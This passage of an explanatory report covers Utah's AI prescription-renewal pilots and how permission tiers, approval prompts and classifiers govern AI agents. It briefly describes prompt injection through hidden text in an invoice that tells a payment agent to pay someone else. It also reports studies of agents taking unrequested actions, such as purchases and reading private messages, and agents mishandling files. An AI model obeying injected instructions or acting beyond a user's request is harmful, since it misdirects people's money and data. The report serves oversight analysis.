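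States can also use existing licensing laws against AI companies. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up license number. The state argued under its Medical Practice Act that the company itself was practicing medicine without a license. The act allows the state to seek an order to stop the practice without first proving that a patient was harmed.

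Some states prefer supervised experiments, or "sandboxes," in which a company can test a product under relaxed rules. Texas opened one in January 2026, but Manatt Health knew of no public reports that anyone had used it by mid-year. Connecticut has ordered a plan for one by 2028. Utah has gone furthest toward letting AI prescribe, using agreements that relax its rules for particular companies rather than a license for AI.

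## What happened when Utah let AI systems renew prescriptions?

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). During the first five months, physicians employed by Doctronic, the company that built the system, checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy and agreed with 91 percent of those the AI recommended. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that the AI can advise a physician, but much weaker evidence that it can prescribe alone.

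### What the state agreed not to enforce

A 2024 law created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. Doctronic already ran a free medical chatbot and sold $39 video visits with physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the company's terms with the state. Despite the word "draft," both sides signed it in October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months, so Doctronic needed an extension to continue past October 2026, and the Office can grant only one, of up to 12 months.

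Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules. For example, the AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, as a human telehealth provider must.

The division also promised not to discipline Doctronic's clinicians for serving only as the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, with no direct contact with patients or other providers.

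Federal law and privacy law still apply, and injured patients can still sue. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and explain how to complain to the state, and it may not sell their data.

### Which drugs, and how a renewal works

Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Before the launch, the state had clinical experts review the list and removed several drugs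 they considered too risky.

The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is looser than it sounds. The list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and physicians normally order periodic blood tests for patients on either drug. In its memo, the Office gives thyroid tests and, for metformin, kidney tests as examples of information that a patient's regular clinic may have and Doctronic may lack.

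A patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service, which stops people from using several accounts to collect the same drug. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name matches, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. The chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

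The system sends a case to a Doctronic physician if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines, or if there are signs of a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

### How physician review shrinks

The signed agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

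| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

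The agreement's only numerical thresholds are for the number of patients. It sets no pass mark for any of the measures, so agreeing with physicians 80 percent of the time would not automatically keep Doctronic in phase one. State officials told the medical board that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before it can advance, but the Office decides what counts as consistent.

Published accounts of the phases disagree. Dinsmore puts the first threshold at 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would take much longer to reach. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians will check only a 10 percent sample in phase two. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the rules may have changed since it was signed.

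### The first five months of results

Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state a study of 500 urgent care visits that compared its AI with the clinicians who had treated the patients. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Medical Economics (2026) reported that this analysis helped officials decide to go ahead. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a poor test for this pilot, because people usually go there with a new problem rather than to renew a long-term prescription.

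The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave its own account about three months after the launch, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In every case where its AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate." Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

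The absence of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring. Physicians had approved every renewal, and State of Utah slides on AI in medicine list the lack of a standard way to report near misses and adverse events as a regulatory gap.

In May the state published figures for the first five months. Doctronic's physicians did the reviewing. The published percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

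| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who agreed that it needed one | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent. The higher figure favors the AI because a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had objected to, but apparently nobody rechecked the ones the first had approved. A second opinion might have turned some of those approvals into objections.

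Reviewers who withheld approval mostly wanted more information, such as a recent lab result, so the 22 cases where neither physician agreed are not necessarily dangerous mistakes. But in phase three, all 22 renewals would go to a pharmacy, and physicians would later review one or two of them.

Nearly a third of the cases the AI passed to a physician did not need one. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Such tuning would probably also let through more renewals that physicians would have questioned, so the 91 percent figure may not hold for a later version.

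The sample was also small. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so if the agreement's threshold of 250 patients applied, the results cover at most 250 people, some of whom renewed several drugs. Even if none of 250 patients had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as about 1.2 percent. The Office has since begun an independent review of Doctronic's data.

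### The medical board asks for a halt

The state's medical licensing board did not know about the pilot until it was already running. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Five officials ran the program, all of them AI specialists and none of them doctors.

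Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it now interacts with something else (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that check, the board said, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

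The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practicing medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI had to ask about the same things the board had listed, and that a physician was approving every renewal. They objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting, and reminded members that their role was advisory. They offered to share the pilot's data and to consult the board on future proposals.

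The physicians' approval is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address the board's concern about phases two and three, when renewals would reach patients before any physician had seen them.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. By then the dispute had begun to ease. The Office set up a joint working group with the board, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a later meeting, lists a new advisory group that includes physicians, pharmacists and policy researchers.

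### Missing records and disputed liability

Doctronic's critics also pointed out that its AI cannot see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a clinic's record may show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that a hospital stopped the drug last week or that the patient is pregnant.

In its May memo, the Office considered requiring patients to either give access to their records or have a free telehealth visit before every renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend one or the other on a patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. A requirement would have shut out some people with no regular doctor, the group the Office expected the pilot to help most. By one estimate, about 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular doctor.

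The Office also argued that ordinary renewals often involve little review. Covering physicians work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without a prescriber's approval. The comparison is fair because, without Doctronic, a patient may get a hurried approval or no drug. But the Office admitted that it had little data on how carefully physicians review renewals. It also conceded that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which is all the pilot covers.

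The Office therefore proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before each renewal of a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and would send the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients on blood thinners would also need to see a physician at about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. According to the state's later slides, Doctronic had dropped one drug and clarified its process for others.

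The memo also covered liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Yet it had bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covered its AI. The Office wanted Doctronic to remove the disclaimer and lift the cap for claims over renewals, because the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The state has since listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot.

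TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured a patient. Mello's commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also warned of "scope creep," in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool and those changes get less scrutiny than the original did. Mello later joined the state's advisory group.

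### What federal law allows

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and federal law raises two problems for AI prescribing. First, the FDA regulates software that directly affects treatment as a medical device. Second, pharmacies may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law." Utah has authorized Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions and promised not to enforce its own licensing rules, but it has not licensed the AI.

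The second problem hardly arises while a licensed physician approves every renewal, but it becomes serious in phase two. The company uses a named prescriber, perhaps to solve this problem, but a court might doubt that someone who never looks at a renewal has prescribed anything.

Doctronic and the state maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman (2026), who had already proposed licensing medical AI, disagreed in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, arguing that the pilot's software meets the FDA's own definition of a device. He added that a bill in Congress to let AI prescribe with state approval would hardly be necessary if the law already clearly allowed it. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

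The FDA had made no public comment when Bressman wrote in April. By July it had signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue, but it doesn't resolve either legal question, and the agency could still decide to intervene.

Bressman's broader complaint was that companies were setting their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and promising to study the results after launch. The Utah agreement largely fits this description. Doctronic wrote the safety plan that the state adopted, and the plan contains no pass marks. But the state reviewed Doctronic's reports and demanded changes within months, which is more oversight than many state nursing boards give to a physician's supervision of an NP.

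### New companies and new prescriptions

Utah approved a second pilot in April 2026, with Legion Health, for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The Utah Department of Commerce justified the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers in most of the state's counties.

In October, Nolla Health went further and announced that its AI would issue initial prescriptions. The AI treats adults with non-severe acne and can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. Nolla says its pilot is the first in the country in which a state regulator has authorized AI to do this.

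ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the three stages that the company described in a blog post. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians review a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a tighter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

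Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has pass marks. To move up a stage, it needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic's phase one results would fail the agreement requirement if the state counted only the first physician's opinion (91 percent) but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97 percent).

The first stage is also too small for a precise test. An AI that physicians would agree with 92 percent of the time in the long run would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement on its first 100 prescriptions. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases, but that is the company's own figure.

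The risk here depends more on the drug than on whether the AI starts or renews it. A mistaken prescription for an acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner, so Nolla's pilot may well be the safer of the two.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same federal questions as Doctronic's, including whether its AI needs FDA review and whether only licensed humans may prescribe the creams.

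Utah has also authorized August AI to renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor therapy plans for women, though neither pilot had begun by October 8. Bruce reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's experiment by then. The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate and asked the medical board to help. Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona and hoped to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss to its list.

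### Compared with a nurse practitioner's agreement

The Doctronic agreement covers much of the same ground as the collaborative practice agreement that an NP signs with a physician:

| | Typical NP agreement | Doctronic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | A list or formulary; the NP can usually start drugs and change doses | About 190 listed drugs; renewals only; no controlled substances |
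| Share reviewed | Often left to the physician and NP | All before issue, then all afterward, then 5 to 10 percent a month |
| Responsible physician | Signs the agreement; a board can discipline poor oversight | Works for Doctronic; the state will not discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber |
| Wider authority | After a set number of hours, in some states | After 250 and then 1,250 patients, if the state is satisfied |
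| Revoking authority | Usually through a complaint and a board's investigation | The state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason |

Doctronic's drug list and review schedule are stricter than those most NPs face. The schedule specifies what share of decisions to review, which many NP agreements do not. If physicians follow it, Doctronic's AI will get closer review than many supervised NPs report getting.

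Utah can also end the pilot far more easily than a nursing board can revoke an NP's license. An NP needs the license to earn a living, and the law protects it with hearings and appeals, while Doctronic has only a temporary exemption.

The physician's role is weaker in Utah's program than in NP oversight. An NP's collaborating physician has a reason to read the charts because their license is at stake, at least in principle. Utah removed that reason for the named prescriber. The physicians who review renewals still have licenses to protect, but they work for Doctronic, which wants to reach the next phase. Some NPs also pay the physicians who oversee them, which creates a similar but less direct conflict of interest.

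Utah officials have considered the nursing model. Their slides for the medical board list four possible long-term approaches: "Collaborative Practice," in which AI would work under a physician's oversight; a license like a physician's; rules modeled on clinical trials; and monitoring throughout a system's life. If Utah chose collaborative practice and followed nursing law closely, it would have to withdraw the named prescriber's protection and hold that physician responsible for overseeing the AI.

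## Can the same tiers sort the actions of AI agents in general?

The tiers sort an agent's individual actions fairly well, but they work poorly as a license for the agent as a whole. The permission settings developers already use for agents resemble the independent and supervised tiers. They mostly lack the collaborative tier, in which the agent acts and a person checks a sample afterward. This matters because people who have to approve every action soon approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones.

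### How agents get permission

An AI agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as reading a file, sending an email or charging a card. The software that runs the agent intercepts each call and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a sensible order for these decisions. Rules that forbid an action apply first, and nothing overrides them. Rules that allow low-risk actions apply next, and a person decides the rest.

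An agent's permissions apply only within the limits of what it can reach. An agent with a read-only login to an accounts system can't change the accounts, whatever its permissions. Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes do little damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe but need a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability.

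People who connect other apps to ChatGPT can choose how often it asks them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read, and make changes that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Anything the app supports |

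Sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase can trigger extra review, and ChatGPT refuses some requests without offering the user a choice. An employer's rules override the employee's, much as a hospital can restrict an NP more tightly than state law does. For agents that companies build in ChatGPT for their own staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists human approval as the default for any action that changes something. The agent's builder can switch that to "Never ask," according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business*.

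Anthropic moved further from human approval in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, looking for any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside site.

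OpenAI's Dots are an example of personal agents that work through a person's own accounts. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI launched them in September 2026 (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026) and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2 (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

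Since November, OpenAI's Dots AI agents have been able to shop through ChatGPT Wallet for US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. The wallet gives the agent a payment token instead of the card number (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

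OpenAI was more cautious in July 2025. Its earlier ChatGPT agent needed active supervision to send an email and refused high-risk actions such as bank transfers, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. The company now expects users to delegate more of their buying over time. A legislature decides when nurse practitioners gain authority, but the developer mostly decides when consumer agents do.

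"Allow," "ask" and "refuse" match the independent, supervised and barred categories if "supervised" has the strict meaning Morrell and colleagues gave it for AI, that a person approves each action beforehand. Neither company's menu has a setting that lets the agent act and then sends one action in ten to a person for review. Companies can build such a review themselves from the agent's logs, but nothing prompts them to.

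### Levels defined by the user's role

The best-known scale for agents comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
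| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to rank the risk of companies' own agents, and traces the levels to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

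Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user at every step, and a simple agent that only does arithmetic can run unattended. State law also separates authority from skill for nurses, so an NP who moves from Oregon to Texas loses independent authority without becoming any less skilled.

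The scale matches the prescribing tiers only roughly. Level 4 resembles strict supervision because the user sees actions before they happen, and level 5 resembles independence because the user can correct the agent only by shutting it down. Review by sample falls between them. The levels also describe how an agent works overall, while state law often gives one NP different authority over different drugs. For an agent with many tools, sorting its actions into tiers is more useful than assigning the whole agent a level.

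Feng and colleagues also propose a way to find an agent's level by experiment. Testers run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increase the user's help until it reaches a target score. The least help it needs determines its level. This is a better basis for authority than hours of practice, but it is in some tension with their claim that autonomy and capability are separate, because an agent earns level 5 just by doing well alone.

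### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives 600 supplier invoices a month and gives an agent access to its email, purchase records and bank account. The dollar limits in this example are invented, and a real company would choose its own.

| Action | Tier | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Can a person check it easily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to orders and deliveries | Independent | Very little until someone pays | Nothing to undo | Yes |
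| Pay a matching invoice of up to $2,000 to the account on file | Collaborative | Small | Usually, through a refund or credit | Yes, from the records |
| Pay a larger invoice, or one that doesn't match its order | Supervised | Large | Slowly, and not always | Yes, if the approver knows what the company ordered |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Barred | Every later payment goes astray | Rarely, once a thief has the money | No, not from the documents alone |
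| Raise its own payment limit or delete payment records | Barred | No clear limit | Not reliably | No, because the evidence may be gone |

An action's potential harm determines whether a person needs to be involved, and whether that person can wait until afterward depends on how easily the action can be undone. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospitals, accepts review after the fact only for actions that people can easily undo, that are too numerous to approve one by one, and that have a reliable alarm for anything unusual. It assigns actions much as this table does, letting an agent read patients' records without approval but requiring a clinician to approve each change to a medication list.

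A company can also make an action more reversible. If the agent schedules small payments two days ahead, a reviewer who reads a sample each morning can cancel a bad one before the money leaves.

An action belongs in the supervised tier if a person can easily check it, and in the barred tier if not. Fraudsters often pose as a supplier and announce a new bank account, and their letters can look perfect. A manager who sees the letter and an "approve" button has no good way to tell it is false, so approval adds little safety. A person should phone the supplier on a number the company already had and then make the change by hand.

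An invoice can also carry hidden text that tells the agent to pay someone else, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8 percent worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's own automated review. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and attackers adapt, so a company using an agent should not rely on it to spot every attack. If the bank connection accepts only accounts already on file, a deceived agent still can't send money to a stranger.

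The table classifies each action separately, so a dishonest supplier could split a $19,000 bill into ten $1,900 invoices, each small enough to avoid prior approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests approval screens that show reviewers the cumulative consequences of an agent's actions. Here, a monthly total for each supplier would serve the same purpose more simply.

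Somebody also has to sort the actions correctly. The federal government assigns drugs to schedules, and pharmacists know which drug is in which. No authority does this for software tools, and one "make payment" tool might move $50 or $50,000. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan built a system in which a language model reads each tool's description and decides what kinds of action it performs, such as spending money or deleting things. When Yan simulated a ban on one kind of action, the system missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of the tools it should have allowed. For a known job such as paying invoices, people should sort the actions by hand.

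### How people use approvals

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. To test how people respond to unsafe ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught the command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in the session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

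Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the classifier let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. Anthropic was arguing for its new default, and the testers may have been less careful than real developers because they were not working on their own code. But they would have had to be several times as careful to match the classifier.

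People move in the same direction as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, these users have moved toward the collaborative tier on their own, though no one has set how much they must check.

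Code review shows a similar trend over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for code written by people did not rise over the same months.

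Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to declining care, but the agents may also have improved. The agents' developers updated all of them during the study, and reviewers would comment less on better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect of experience persisted after adjusting for the size of each submission. It found only weak signs of laziness in the wording of the comments. Reviewers clearly become more lenient toward agents, but it is unclear how much of that leniency is a mistake.

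Yan found that setting rules in advance can make things worse. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each.

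| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 40% |
| AI model referred some actions | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote standing rules | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they said yes two-thirds of the time. Some of the gap in approvals arises because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompts. But the rule-writers also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, so this doesn't explain the whole gap. Yan filled part of this group later, without random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison. All three groups said they felt in control.

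Like an NP agreement that leaves the amount of review open, a rule that says "ask" commits nobody to anything.

Prompts are also often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

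People do object when they are asked rarely and the question is easy to follow. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task, and users reject 39 percent of those plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This is a strong reason to keep the invoice agent's supervised tier small. If all 600 payments needed approval, the manager would see about 30 every working day. If only the large or mismatched ones did, and there were 40 of those, the manager would see about two a day and might actually read them.

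### What an exam can predict

A licensing exam covers a small part of what a nurse will do, but it works as a license requirement because people who can answer hard questions can nearly always handle easy ones. This is less true of AI models, so a high score on a hard exam is weaker evidence that a model can do simple tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged an estimated 86 percent when success meant answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

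If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 right in a row only about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is much higher because a model tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly and get the rest right every time. An invoice agent that fails this way might read thousands of invoices correctly but misread one supplier's layout every month.

Models and people also had trouble with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, but the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of all wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. In two fifths of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An agent that reads scanned invoices could make that kind of mistake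 with an amount or an account number.

These results don't measure how reliable agents are at work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrong, and the models had no tools, while a working agent can use a calculator. People got 91 percent of the original questions right on one try, and nobody tested them for consistency. The study gives good reason to distrust general exams as a guide to particular jobs, but much weaker reason to think that agents are worse than people.

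A company can avoid the problem by testing the agent on the job itself. It could run the agent on 3,000 past invoices, repeating each several times and making small changes in layout. If the agent made no mistakes, the company could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar invoices was below one in 1,000. No nursing board could put a nurse through 3,000 test cases before issuing a license. The estimate would not cover invoices unlike those tested, such as ones involving a new kind of fraud.

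### When the agent changes

A nurse's license belongs to one person, but an agent can change overnight if its developer releases a new model, or if the company using it rewrites its instructions or connects another tool. Test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

A model's consistency can change a lot with a new version or a different setting. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 percent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92 percent when it reasoned at length and 74 percent on its low-effort setting. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 81 percent on low effort, so the newer version may have been worse on that setting, though the margins of error overlap.

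Examiners who test people's skill at working with AI have the same difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that changing the model or its instructions can shift the results in an unknown direction, so examiners should treat the changed test as a new one and recalibrate it.

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, instructions, tools and working environment. If any of these changed, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to apply again, with a faster process for minor updates. This is stricter than Morrell and colleagues' plan, which would let many updates through without a new review. Deciding which updates are minor would be difficult, because a one-line change to an agent's instructions can alter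 what it does.

Retesting is at least easy, since the company could replay the same 3,000 invoices whenever anything changed. It could also keep the old version in service until the new one passed, but only if the old version stayed available. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its users' requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their final evaluation. A company that rents its model should therefore ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes, or have the agent's authority drop automatically to the supervised tier until it passes again.

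### Who answers for an agent

A nurse practitioner who makes a mistake can be sued or disciplined. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so a person or company has to bear the consequences of its mistakes.

Although the person who clicked "approve" is the easiest to blame, they are often the least able to prevent the mistake. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were missing about 95 percent of the dangerous commands. Blaming the approver makes more sense when that person sees two requests a day and has the information to judge them.

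The records may not even identify a person. OpenAI's workspace agents can act through the account of whoever is using them or through a shared account that belongs to the agent. A payment made through the shared account might be traceable only to the agent. The fingerprint scan in ChatGPT Wallet ties each purchase to a person, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that the buyer agreed to the purchase.

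When an agent that handles invoices makes a mistake, the company running it usually loses its own money, so it already has a good reason to be careful. When a prescriber makes a mistake, the patient suffers the harm. Liability matters most for agents that post about other people, handle customers' data or trade on someone's behalf, because their mistakes, like prescribing errors, can harm people other than those responsible for them.

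Morrell and colleagues' plan for medical AI offers a partial solution for other agents. A named person would sign each agent's protocol, review the sample and risk losing the right to run agents. Some states cap how many NPs a physician may cover, and a similar cap would stop a company from naming one employee as the overseer of 5,000 agents.

An administrator can revoke an agent's authority in seconds, but the company could then launch a new agent with the same model and the same faults. A nurse who loses a license can't return the next day under another name. To last, a ban would have to cover the company, the responsible person or every agent built the same way.

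## What changes when every copy of an AI system makes the same error?

Copies of one AI system don't necessarily make more errors than a group of NPs, but they make the same errors at the same time. If the system and each NP are equally likely to be wrong about some kind of patient, the average number of errors is the same. Usually a few of the NPs are wrong, so the harm is spread out, whereas the AI system is usually right about every such patient and occasionally wrong about all of them.

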